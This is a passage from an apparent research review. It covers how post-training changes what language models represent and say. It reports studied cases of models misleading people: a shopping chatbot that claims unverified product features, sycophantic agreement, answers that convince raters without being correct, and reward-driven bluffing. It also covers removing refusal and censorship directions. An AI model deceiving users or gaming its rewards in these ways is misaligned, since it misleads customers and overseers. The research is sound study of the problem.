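$$t = \bar{h}_{\text{true}} - \bar{h}_{\text{false}}$$

They built one probe from the base model's $t$ and another from the post-trained model's, and tested both on the post-trained model's activations. The base model's probe was about as accurate as the other. For Llama, it classified 95.9% of the statements about cities correctly, compared with 94.7% for the post-trained model's probe. Across six topics, its accuracy was at most 2.3 percentage points lower than that of the post-trained model's probe.

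Adding or subtracting the base model's $t$ also reversed the post-trained model's verdicts. Afterward, Llama rated "The city of Paris is in France" as false with near certainty, and gave a 94% probability that "The city of Paris is in China" was true. The direction therefore affects the model's verdicts and isn't just a leftover that a probe can detect. But tests on these statements can't show whether it represents truth or what raters would approve of.

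Du and colleagues found a refusal direction in the same way, by subtracting the average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones. Removing this direction from a model's activations should make it refuse less, and adding it should make it refuse more. They tried this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's post-trained version, with directions taken from three models:

| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after removing it (%) | Harmless requests refused after adding it (%) |
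|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1 | 100 |
| Tülu 3 8B, SFT version | 36 | 98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Base | 95 | 8 |

The base model refused 21% of the harmful requests, but its direction had almost no effect on the assistant, so the assistant's refusals must depend largely on something else.

This conclusion fits some models better than others. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the base model's direction lowered refusals of harmful requests only from 98% to 87%, much as in Llama. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B, a very small model, it lowered them from 85% to 13%, while removing the assistant's own direction lowered them to 4%. Adding the base model's direction worked less well in Qwen, which refused 27% of harmless requests instead of 68%. Qwen therefore looks like a partial exception, although Du and colleagues count it as confirming their result.

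None of this shows that human ratings created the new direction. Tülu's SFT version refused 99% of the harmful requests without any preference training. Du and colleagues suggest that DPO may later have weakened its tendency to refuse, because Meta's Instruct model, which went through DPO, was harder to push into refusing. But Meta trained Instruct separately from Tülu and on different data, so we can't attribute the difference to DPO.

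A post-trained model may also retain information that it refuses to give. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) found that such information can often still be decoded from the model's activations.

### Confidence

Post-trained models also differ from their base models in confidence, the probability they give to the words they write. One suspected cause was a small group of neurons in the last layer, called entropy neurons. They scale the scores of all words together, which makes the model more or less confident without changing which word scores highest.

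Du and colleagues identified ten entropy neurons in each model. For Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, the base and post-trained versions shared eight to ten of these neurons, with nearly identical properties in both. They conclude that entropy neurons can't account for the difference in confidence between the versions, and leave its cause as an open question.

This conclusion goes a little too far, because it rests only on a comparison of the neurons' weights. The toxic neurons in GPT-2 also kept their weights, but DPO silenced them by changing the activations that reached them. Entropy neurons could likewise become more or less active after post-training, even with the same weights. Ruling this out would require measuring how active they are in both versions of the model on the same text.

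### Names the model recognises

An assistant should answer a question if it knows the answer and say so if it doesn't. Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found part of the mechanism for this in Gemma 2 2B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a style.

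Some of these features indicated whether the model recognised a name. Ferrando and colleagues used them to make the model refuse questions about people it knew, or invent details about people it didn't know instead of refusing. Attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one word to another, normally bring a name's attributes to the end of the prompt. The features interfered with these heads and so seem to affect recall as well as the decision to answer.

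The autoencoder was trained only on the base model, yet its features also controlled refusals in the chat version. The base model must already have distinguished familiar names from unfamiliar ones, although it had not been trained specifically to admit ignorance. Chat training appears to have linked this distinction to a new response, refusal.

This may be compatible with the finding that the base model's refusal direction hardly works in the assistant, because Du and colleagues studied refusals of harmful requests, while Ferrando and colleagues studied questions about unfamiliar names. Post-training could build the first kind of refusal largely from scratch and the second on something the model had already learned in pretraining.

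*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in a commercial assistant, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, and features for familiar names such as Michael Jordan suppress the refusal. This would explain some false answers. The name of Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, may be familiar enough to suppress the refusal even if the model lacks the fact the user wants, in which case it makes one up. In this account, the model's readiness to answer depends on how familiar the name is, which is only a rough guide to whether it has stored the fact. Presumably a model can also decline to state a fact it has encoded because the name looks unfamiliar.

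### Partisan features that fall silent

Tam also examined Llama 3.1 8B's activations on the 84 unfinished sentences, which the model had completed with partisan text before post-training and balanced text after it.

The main instrument was a linear probe that separates Republican from Democratic text. Tam trained it on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, using activations $h$ from layer 18 of the post-trained model. The probe gives each text a score

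$$s = h \cdot \omega$$

where $\omega$ is the partisan direction and a positive score indicates Republican text. On the 84 prompts, the base model's scores ran from −0.50 to 1.25, a range of 1.75. The post-trained model's ran from −0.01 to 0.39, a range of about 0.40. The standard deviation also fell by more than two thirds, from 0.235 to 0.07, so a few extreme prompts can't account for the whole difference.

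Tam then trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features on the tweets. Tam read the tweets that most strongly activated the most informative features and picked out five features with recognisable political content. One responded to attacks on Joe Biden, for instance, and another to calls for progressive legislation. In the post-trained model, all five were inactive on every prompt. The number of features active on at least one prompt fell from 706 to 244.

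To test whether these features affect what the models write, Tam added some of them to the activations during generation. With the anti-Biden feature added, the base model continued "DEI programs in the federal government are" with "a joke", while the post-trained model still described what the programmes are designed to promote. Advice on cooking a steak barely changed in either model. Tam concludes that post-training keeps the partisan structure but disconnects it from the output, and calls the resulting neutrality a mask.

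The contrast between the two models under steering is the best evidence for this conclusion, though it comes from only 12 prompts. The probe scores are much weaker evidence. Tam fitted the probe to the post-trained model and acknowledges that its scores for the base model have no reliable partisan meaning. The wider range may partly result from using a probe fitted to a different model.

Even in the post-trained model, the scores reflect more than politics. Their average was 0.169, on the Republican side, although the text was balanced. Tam traces 68% of this average to a constant that reflects the tweets used to train the autoencoder. Most of the features' contribution came from one feature that responds to formal text with numbered points, which happened to be more common in Republican tweets.

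The prompt format may also have narrowed the range. The post-trained model's replies begin a new sentence instead of finishing the given one, which would happen if every prompt ended with the same tokens introducing an assistant's reply. Activations read at those tokens would be more alike across the 84 prompts, whatever their subjects.

The inactivity of the five features is less striking than it sounds, because they were rarely active in the first place. Tam names two that were active in the base model, one on a single prompt and the other on six. Three of those six prompts were about a healthy breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car. That makes seven activations out of a possible 420. Someone else reading the same tweets might also have chosen different features.

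Post-training also cannot have cut the connection completely, because in earlier work Tam reversed some of the post-trained model's positions by pushing its activations along the whole partisan direction. Steering also shifts the probe score by the same amount in both models, which Tam takes as a sign that the partisan representation still responds. But adding a fixed pattern to the activations changes the score by a fixed amount in any model, so the equal shift follows from the arithmetic.

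All of these results come from one model, which Meta trained with SFT, rejection sampling and DPO. They can't show which of the three made its answers neutral, or whether reinforcement learning would have had the same effect.

### Is there a core under the mask?

SFT and RLHF change the same weights that hold a model's knowledge and skills. For this reason, Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that post-training produces a different model, not the old one with a removable filter on top. The old model wasn't neutral either, since the pretraining text already has its own norms, biases and omissions.

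Lin's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with published weights. In the official app, filters outside the model interrupt or overwrite replies on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Running the model without the app avoids these filters, but some of the censorship is in the weights, and removing it took further training or direct changes to the weights. Independent groups that did this reported far fewer political refusals and largely the same benchmark results. Lin concludes that the censorship was more than superficial but not permanent.

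The point about shared weights applies even to Tam's version of the picture, in which the base model is partisan and the neutrality is the mask, though the point about neutrality does not. Lin is right that no part of the network is set aside for knowledge and protected from later training. SFT can change more than 90% of the weights. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject changes the activations even on the first few words of random text, clearly enough for researchers to identify the subject. Narrow fine-tuning may leave stronger traces than training a general assistant, but the result is still hard to reconcile with a mask that affects only the situations it was made for.

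But shared weights don't imply that the knowledge has changed. DPO adjusted weights throughout GPT-2 but left the toxic patterns nearly unchanged. Post-training altered Llama's activations enough to make them unreliable in the base model, yet the base model's representations of facts still worked in the assistant. Evidently, a network can keep much of what its weights encode even when most of them change.

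The evidence therefore supports a limited version of the mask picture. In models with 7 or 8 billion weights, simple and widely known facts remain usable in their old form after post-training, while some behaviours, such as refusing harmful requests, depend on partly new mechanisms. These experiments hardly test rare facts, the ones that models most often encode but fail to recall. A shift in the activations like the one that steered GPT-2 away from insults could also make a rare fact harder to recall, and a map averaged over hundreds of statements about well-known cities would not reveal it.

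## When does human approval pull a model's statements away from what it represents as true?

For simple facts, a base model's direction for truth still separates true statements from false ones after post-training, but the post-trained model's answers may not follow it. Raters reward answers they like, and they can like an answer for many reasons besides truth, such as good news, a confident tone or agreement with what they already think. If training rewards these qualities enough, a model can learn to make claims that conflict with information it has.

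### A shopping assistant trained to please

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that help people shop. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without regard for whether it is true. In each scenario, the chatbot's prompt describes three products with eight features each. The customer sees only the prices and asks which products have a feature they need.

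One customer wants a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Two of the three products have one, and the prompt doesn't specify the filter type of the third, which is the cheapest at $268. Llama 3 8B originally named the two products with the filter and recommended the cheaper of them, at $302. After training for customer satisfaction, it recommended the $268 vacuum as the cheapest option that "may meet your requirement" and didn't mention that the filter type was unknown.

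The trained chatbots came from an earlier paper by largely the same group, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Both papers call the method RLHF, but the feedback during training came from a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, rather than from people. This model simulated the customer. It chatted with the assistant, decided what to buy, and picked the better of two such conversations before it was shown whether the product was suitable. The training set had 10,000 of these comparisons.

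To test the result, Liang and colleagues varied what the prompt said about the requested feature of the cheapest product. The table shows how often, in per cent, the chatbot claimed that this product had the feature:

| Feature according to the prompt | Llama 3 8B before | Llama 3 8B after | Llama 2 7B before | Llama 2 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5 | 97.8 | 76.5 | 94.5 |
| Not specified | 20.9 | 84.5 | 22.3 | 79.1 |
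| Absent | 11.8 | 67.9 | 18.8 | 70.9 |

A chatbot that had become worse at reading its prompt would also make more false claims. To rule this out, Liang and colleagues asked the model a separate multiple-choice question: does the product have the feature, yes (1) or no (2)? They took the probability of "1" as the first token of the reply to be the model's belief $p$. They then compared it with the claim $y$, which is 1 if the chatbot told the customer that the feature was present and 0 if it said the opposite. Their "Bullshit Index" is

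$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - |r(p,y)|, \qquad r(p,y) = \frac{\bar{p}_{y=1} - \bar{p}_{y=0}}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between belief and claim, $\bar{p}_{y=1}$ and $\bar{p}_{y=0}$ are the average beliefs behind positive and negative claims, $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of the beliefs, and $q$ is the share of claims that are positive. The index is 0 if the claims follow the beliefs perfectly and 1 if the two are unrelated. A model that always claimed the opposite of its belief would also score 0, because a systematic liar has to keep track of the truth.

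Training raised the index by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). The chatbot made many more positive claims, even when its measured belief in them was low. Liang and colleagues conclude that it had become less committed to reporting the truth about the products, rather than confused about them.

"Indifference" may be too strong a word. The index rises when a model makes the same claim nearly every time, even if the beliefs behind its positive and negative claims stay equally far apart. If those beliefs differ by one standard deviation, the index is 0.5 when half the claims are positive and 0.7 when 90% are. The trained Llama 3 still claimed a feature more often when it was present (98%) than when it was absent (68%). It may just need less evidence than before to make a positive claim.

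The measure of belief is also limited because it uses the model's answer to a differently worded question rather than its activations. It does show that the trained model could often still give the right answer in another format. But the facts were in the prompt, so the model didn't have to recall them from pretraining. The experiment shows that rewarding satisfaction can make a model's claims diverge from information in its prompt, but it is only indirect evidence about stored facts.

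Liang and colleagues also used OpenAI's o3-mini to check the answers for misleading language. Paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression, rose by 57.8% in the shopping scenarios, and unsupported claims rose by 55.6%. In 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of assistants, the increases were only 8–10%. These figures depend on a vague standard, since people who checked for the same faults barely agreed with one another beyond chance, although o3-mini matched the majority's verdict in 70–90% of cases.

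### Rating the advice after the purchase

The simulated customer approved of bad advice because it gave its rating before seeing the consequences. Liang and colleagues therefore tried showing it the consequences first, a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). After the customer decides what to buy, a model simulates the outcome, for instance that the new television lacks the 8K resolution the customer asked for. The customer compares the conversations only after seeing this outcome. The outcome does not depend on how the chatbot described the product, so a false description that leads to a bad purchase no longer gets a good rating.

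The customer's real benefit is scored from −1 to 1. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $1,250 when the cheapest one costs $1,000 scores 0.8.

When Llama 2 7B was trained by reinforcement learning on immediate ratings, its average satisfaction rating reached 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, while the customer's benefit fell to −0.71. When the ratings were instead given after seeing simulated outcomes, satisfaction was 0.41 and the benefit was 0.18. The simulation did not have to be very accurate, since the benefit was still 0.12 when Llama 2 7B itself simulated the outcomes instead of the 70B model.

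The group then tested two versions of Llama 3 8B, one trained with DPO on immediate comparisons and the other with DPO on hindsight comparisons. In the test, 200 people each received prepared answers from one of the two versions.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
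| Benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People rated the misleading chatbot as highly as the other one until they found out what they had bought. These ratings are better evidence about human approval than the training runs because they came from real people. But the study hid the product features, so participants couldn't check what the chatbot told them, as real shoppers often can by reading the product page.

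Training on the shopping task also slightly affected other tasks. In HaluEval, a test in which the model judges whether an answer contains invented facts, Llama 3 8B's accuracy on question answering was 57% before training. It fell to 50%, about what guessing would give, after training on immediate ratings, and was 58% after training on ratings given with hindsight. The starting score was already close to guessing, so the drop may not reflect much lost ability.

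Hindsight works only if the rater sees the consequences of a false statement. A customer soon notices that a television has the wrong resolution, but someone who asks where Oasis played their first gig may never find out that the answer was wrong. Overly negative advice can also go unnoticed. In the study with people, participants who bought nothing learned no more about the products, so they could not tell whether the chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase.

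### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse a user's view even when it is wrong. Researchers usually measure it by asking a question neutrally and then again with a hint such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". If a model answers "Canberra" to the neutral question and "Sydney" to a user who suggests Sydney, it has encoded the capital of Australia, but the hint has made Sydney more salient relative to Canberra. Unlike the shopping test, this test can involve facts the model learned in pretraining.

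In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues drew wide attention to the link between sycophancy and human feedback. They found sycophancy in five leading assistants across several writing tasks. They also found in preference data that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities.

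In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because the new version was too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it said weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. This explanation fits the research, but it is the company's own diagnosis of an update that included several changes, and outsiders can't repeat the training without one of them to test its effect.

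Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when preference training should have this effect. They start from the formula that multiplies each answer's old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. Take a prompt in which the user is wrong, and let $a$ be the starting model's probability of agreeing. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the answers that agree with the user, and $m_0$ the average over those that correct the user. Training then changes the probability of agreement by

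$$\frac{a(1-a)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{a\,m_1 + (1-a)\,m_0}$$

Agreement becomes more common if $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$, and less common if it is smaller. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and agreeing answers have a reward one point higher than corrections. A model that agreed with the user 30% of the time will then agree 54% of the time, while a model that agreed 1% of the time will agree 2.7% of the time. The same raters therefore do much more damage when the starting model sometimes agrees with the user than when it almost always corrects the user.

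Training can make agreement more common even when corrections get a higher average reward. For example, if corrections always get a reward of 0.5, while one agreeing answer in ten gets 3 and the others get 0, corrections average 0.5 and agreement averages 0.3. With $\beta$ set to 10, which keeps the model close to its starting point, training makes agreement slightly rarer. With $\beta$ set to 1, training makes agreement more common, because the formula gives so much weight to the few flattering answers that get a reward of 3.

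Shapira and colleagues trace the rewards to the raters. They suggest that some raters may choose an answer that agrees with the user because it seems more supportive, and others because they share the user's mistake. If the second reason matters, the problem should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as with ChatGPT's thumbs-up button. This part of their argument is a conjecture.

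Researchers used public reward models to score answers to questions in which the user had made a mistake. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsements received a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on the prompts where the rewards favoured endorsement, and less sycophantic on the others. A version trained with full reinforcement learning was more sycophantic overall than the SFT version.

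These reward models favoured correcting the user on most prompts. This makes it hard to accept the claim in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) that sycophancy is built into preference comparisons and that more data can't remove it. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) offers a narrower explanation, that a single reward mixes people's displeasure at errors with their displeasure at being contradicted. If so, developers might be able to separate the two. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief, and calculate the smallest penalty that keeps training from increasing agreement. They did not train a model with this penalty, and doing so would require a reliable way to detect agreement and to know which users are wrong.

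### Convincing the rater

A rater who checks the facts can still make mistakes when the answer is long or technical. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether models learn to exploit such mistakes. They gave people 3–10 minutes to judge whether a model's answers to questions about long passages, or its solutions to programming problems, were correct. After RLHF, the answers convinced more people but were not correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the passage questions and 18 for the programming problems.

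Wen et al.'s *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* became a standard reference for the idea that approval teaches models to mislead, but its evidence is now in doubt. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports major bugs in the code and argues that they made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll corrected the bugs for one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. Wen has defended the setup as realistic.

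Chandna and colleagues question whether this study shows that a model under normal training acts on an incentive to mislead people. They do not dispute that optimising for human feedback creates that incentive. The study's figures should carry little weight until someone repeats all of the experiments with corrected code. The trial with 200 shoppers supports a conclusion similar to the study's, but it covers a much narrower setting and uses a chatbot trained on simulated ratings.

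### Overconfidence

Post-training can also distort how sure a model appears to be. When a calibrated model gives answers a probability of 70%, for example, about 70% of them are right. In its technical report on GPT-4 (2023), OpenAI compared the base and post-trained models on multiple-choice exam questions. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.7 percentage points in the base model and 7.4 points in the post-trained one.

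Human ratings can make a model overconfident without any loss of knowledge. Suppose a model splits its probability 70 to 30 between two answers and the first is right 70% of the time. If raters can't tell which is right but prefer the one that sounds more typical, the formula for typicality bias with $\gamma = 2$ changes the split to 84 to 16. The model is now overconfident, because the first answer is still right only 70% of the time. It is unclear whether this happened to GPT-4, since OpenAI's comparison covers all of post-training, not only the part that used ratings.

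Later work suggests that post-trained models keep some of this information. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked models trained with RLHF to state their confidence. The stated figures usually matched the models' accuracy better than the token probabilities did. A user who looked only at the probabilities would therefore underestimate how well such a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

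Training without human approval can also make models overconfident. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found that GRPO, which developers often use with automatic checks, makes models overconfident about outcomes that involve chance. Damani and colleagues (2026) respond to the general problem by rewarding a model for stating an accurate level of confidence as well as for being correct, as Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) describe in *Honesty Is a Race*.

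### When an unproved answer pays better

Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments isolate the incentive to make claims that nobody can check. The rewards come from a program rather than people, so the results are not direct evidence about human approval. But they show precisely how the size of a reward can determine whether a model keeps reporting what it can work out.

In one task, the model reads a short Python function and decides whether it is correct. For example, one faulty function should compute a term of an arithmetic sequence as `a + (n - 1) * d` but uses `a + (n - 2) * d`. If the model answers "buggy", it must also supply an input that reveals the fault, such as one for which the function returns 7 instead of 9. A scoring program checks the input and gives a reward of $r$ if it reveals the fault and nothing if it doesn't. If the model answers "correct", the program gives a fixed reward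 of $b$ without checking the answer, because testing can't prove that a function has no faults.

If the function is faulty, "correct" is a bluff that always earns $b$. An honest attempt earns $r$ only if the example works. If that happens with probability $p$, the attempt earns $pr$ on average. GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average, so it should favour honest attempts when

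$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

For their main test, Bottman and Oblomkov used logic puzzles in which the model decides whether a statement follows from a list of facts and rules. When the statement does not follow, the honest answer is to say so and list everything that does, and the bluff is to claim without proof that the statement follows. One model gave a valid list in 66% of its attempts. With $b = 1$ and $r = 1.39$, an attempt at the honest answer earned 0.92 on average and a bluff earned 1. In three training runs, the share of these puzzles that the model answered honestly fell from 94% to between 4% and 15%, then recovered only to between 20% and 47%.

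They then first trained the same starting model with rewards only for valid proofs and lists, which raised its success rate to 77%. Under the same rewards as before, an attempt now received an average reward of 1.07. In three further runs, the model ended up answering 78–82% of these puzzles honestly. However, the earlier training had also made the model more settled in its answers to the puzzles where the statement does follow, which helps for a separate reason.

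Rewarding a model for saying that a statement follows also makes it more likely to say so on puzzles where the statement doesn't follow. Early in training, this pushes the model towards bluffing even if $pr/b$ is somewhat above 1. On the code task, models just above this threshold nearly stopped reporting faults before they began to recover. But across the seven conditions, no run with $pr/b$ above 1 ended in collapse, which Bottman and Oblomkov define as 20% honest answers or fewer.

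Just below the threshold, some runs recovered. At a ratio of 0.95, all four runs on an easier version of the logic task ended with 68–85% honest answers, and at 0.93 one of two runs recovered. $p$ rises as the model improves at the task during training. In the runs at 0.95, it rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which lifted the ratio to 1.07 before honest attempts disappeared. The race in the paper's title is between this improvement and the loss of honest attempts. To test the explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the check with a lottery that rewarded honest answers at random, with the same average reward at the start. Improvement then brought no extra reward, and all nine lottery runs below the threshold collapsed.

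Increasing the reward for honest answers also has a limit, because too large a reward can teach models to report faults that don't exist. At a ratio of 3, both code models became much better at spotting faults, but the share of correct functions they called correct fell during training from 80% to 45% for one model and from 74% to 52% for the other.

A rater who approves the statement "this program is correct" without being able to verify it creates much the same incentive as the fixed reward $b$. The threshold may not apply directly to human feedback, though, because raters disagree with one another and a reward model only approximates their choices. The experiments also used small models of at most 3.8 billion weights, and many of the measured thresholds come from a single run each.

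To examine models that had learned to bluff, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a linear probe on the easier logic task before reinforcement learning and then left it unchanged. In the ten models that collapsed, the probe's scores still separated puzzles where the statement followed from those where it did not, with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99. The models evidently still represented the difference, although they now said that nearly all the statements followed. But the scores had shifted towards "follows", so at its original cutoff the probe misclassified 55–98% of the puzzles where the statement did not follow, and its classifications alone would have suggested that the distinction was gone.

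The shift suggests that the probe's direction reflects the model's answer as well as the truth. But the model's output is almost always the same, so it can't by itself explain why the scores separate the puzzles so well. Bottman and Oblomkov report this for only one task, in which the model worked out the truth from rules in the prompt. The result may not hold for facts learned in pretraining, because the model would have to keep them in the weights that training is changing.

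## Can training after pretraining add, recover or destroy knowledge?

Raghavendra and colleagues' experiment with news events showed that SFT can add facts to a model. Later training affects the facts already there differently depending on the kind of training. Most of the evidence comes from studies of training with example answers and automatic checks, and little from studies of training with human ratings.

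### Example answers the model could not have given

Much of the later work starts from an experiment by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They fine-tuned a model to answer questions from memory, and varied how many of the example answers were facts it didn't know. The model learned these new facts much more slowly than facts that agreed with what it already knew. As it learned them, it also gave more false answers about things it had known before.

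One explanation for the false answers is that training on answers the model can't support teaches it to produce something of the right form anyway. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) takes this view and weights each example by how well the model knows the answer. Accuracy stayed about the same as with ordinary SFT, and the model became better at expressing uncertainty about things it didn't know. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, by Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, instead describes the false answers as a by-product of knowledge that degrades during training.

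Fine-tuning can impair a model's recall as well as teach it to guess. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia collection. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 68.0% to 87.4%, but on other TriviaQA questions it fell from 67.2% to 54.6%. Guessing where it used to decline would not make the model get fewer answers right, so the training must have impaired recall, at least for questions in this format. Yet the model's score on the MMLU exam rose from 68.7% to 71.3%, which is evidence against a general loss of knowledge. The higher score doesn't prove that the trivia survived, because MMLU is multiple-choice and covers different facts.

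If unknown facts in the examples cause the trouble, removing them should help. Becker and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on 3,468 example answers. Their own method removes claims that the base model can't recall. They also tried training the base model on answers it had written itself. In the biography test, Wikipedia supported 34.0% of the resulting model's claims, slightly less than after ordinary SFT, presumably because the base model's own answers contain many errors. Removing claims to which the base model gave a low probability raised the figure to 45.1%, a little under half the improvement from their own method.

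Their own method produced the larger gain, but it also cut the number of supported claims from 5,061 to 2,561. The number of unsupported claims, worked out from the percentages, fell from about 9,000 to 2,000. The gain came from the model saying less about the 500 people, mostly by leaving out false claims, rather than from added knowledge. Almost all its refusals concerned people about whom the ordinary version had fabricated claims, although on a second test it also refused some questions about well-known subjects. As a causal check, Becker and colleagues changed only the share of known claims in otherwise identical training data, and they report that this reproduced the effect.

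### Preferences between true and false sentences

Preference training can run into the same problem. Long answers usually mix true and false sentences, and DPO raises the probability of everything in the preferred answer, errors included. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, had a program mark each sentence as correct or incorrect. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote several answers to each of about 8,000 questions, and the answers with the highest and lowest shares of correct sentences formed a pair. For the preferred answer $y_w$, made up of sentences $s_i$, the training then used only

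$$\sum_{i:\ s_i \text{ correct}} \log \frac{\pi(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})}$$

and for the rejected answer only the incorrect sentences. No human ratings entered these pairs.

On questions about topics absent from the training set, the share of correct sentences rose from 49.2% to 77.5%, compared with 68.4% for ordinary DPO. However, the program that graded this test had also graded the training answers. With a different grader, which counts individual facts, the improvement was smaller, from 19.4% to 25.6%, and the number of correct facts per answer stayed almost the same (5.9). In biographies, the average number of false claims fell from 31.6 to 15.2, but the number of correct ones also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2. As in Becker and colleagues' experiment, much of the improvement came from the model leaving claims out.

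In one variant, Gu and colleagues let the model consult a reference document while it wrote the preferred answers, but not the rejected ones. After training on these pairs, only 39.4% of its sentences were correct, a smaller share than before any of this training. It wrote 877 correct sentences instead of 461, and 1,347 incorrect ones instead of 476. The preferred answers probably contained many facts that the model hadn't stored, so it learned to write detailed answers without knowing the details. The same problem could arise when human raters compare answers written by experts or stronger models. It is less likely when the model writes both answers from memory.

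Gu and colleagues think their method does more than change the probabilities of answers. They suggest that a model stores topics in something like a network, that it easily confuses nearby topics, and that factual training changes the distances between them. In support, they found that training on the topics nearest to those in the test helped most. The best of several sampled answers also became more factual, which they take as a sign that the model's internal knowledge had changed.

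Both results could occur without the model forming a new structure. Training on one topic would affect related topics whenever the model uses the same weights for both. If a correct answer has a probability of 0.1%, it has a 6% chance of appearing at least once in 64 attempts. Raising its probability to 2% increases that chance to 73%. Changing probabilities can therefore greatly improve the best of 64 answers, even if the model had stored the fact all along.

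### Practice at finding stored facts

*Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence that training can recover knowledge. In one test, models must say what medical codes stand for. In the ICD-9-CM classification, for example, 57.95 is the replacement of an indwelling urinary catheter. An ordinary assistant tends to name the wrong procedure immediately, whereas a reasoning model first recalls the chapter, then the range from 57.0 to 57.99, and then the procedure.

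DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary assistant, chose the right description for 54.1% of the codes, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did so for 77.8%. When the prompt told both models to go through the hierarchy step by step, DeepSeek-V3 rose to 71.7% and DeepSeek-R1 to 79.2%. A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so DeepSeek-V3 must already have stored much of the knowledge it had failed to use. This fits WikiProfile's finding that thinking mostly brings out facts the model has already encoded.

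Released models differ in more than one way, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment with versions of Qwen3. They used a text collection to estimate how often a fact's subject and answer appear together. They trained the models on facts whose subject and answer never appeared together and tested them on facts whose subject and answer often did. The models had failed three times in a row on every fact in both sets. The two sets involved different kinds of relation, so the training could not reveal the test answers.

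| Training of Qwen3 8B on the same facts | Test facts recalled (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| SFT on the reference answers | 0.96 |
| SFT on its own correct answers, collected once | 2.40 |
| SFT on its own correct answers, collected again for every batch | 9.62 |
| Reinforcement learning with answers collected once | 3.37 |
| Reinforcement learning with fresh answers | 10.1 |

The effect depended on repeated practice on the model's own current attempts, which SFT could provide almost as well as reinforcement learning. A program decided which answers were correct, so the effect didn't require raters. A rater who can recognise correct answers might produce a similar effect, but the experiment didn't test that.

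The gain is modest, since about 90% of the test facts were still not recalled, and the larger Qwen3 30B recalled only 7.05%. The starting score of zero also makes the gain look slightly larger than it is. A model that gets a fact right one time in five will fail three times in a row about half the time, so some of these facts would have been recalled on a fourth attempt without any training. The very low score after ordinary SFT suggests that this effect is small, though SFT may have made recall worse.

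Some training does increase the number of true statements in longer answers. In *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3.1 8B check its own statements against Wikipedia and rewarded it for true and informative ones. On questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts, the number of correct facts per answer rose from 4.6 to 6.2 and the number of false ones fell from 2.4 to 2.1, a change that saying less can't explain. In biographies, which this training didn't include, the number of correct facts did not rise.

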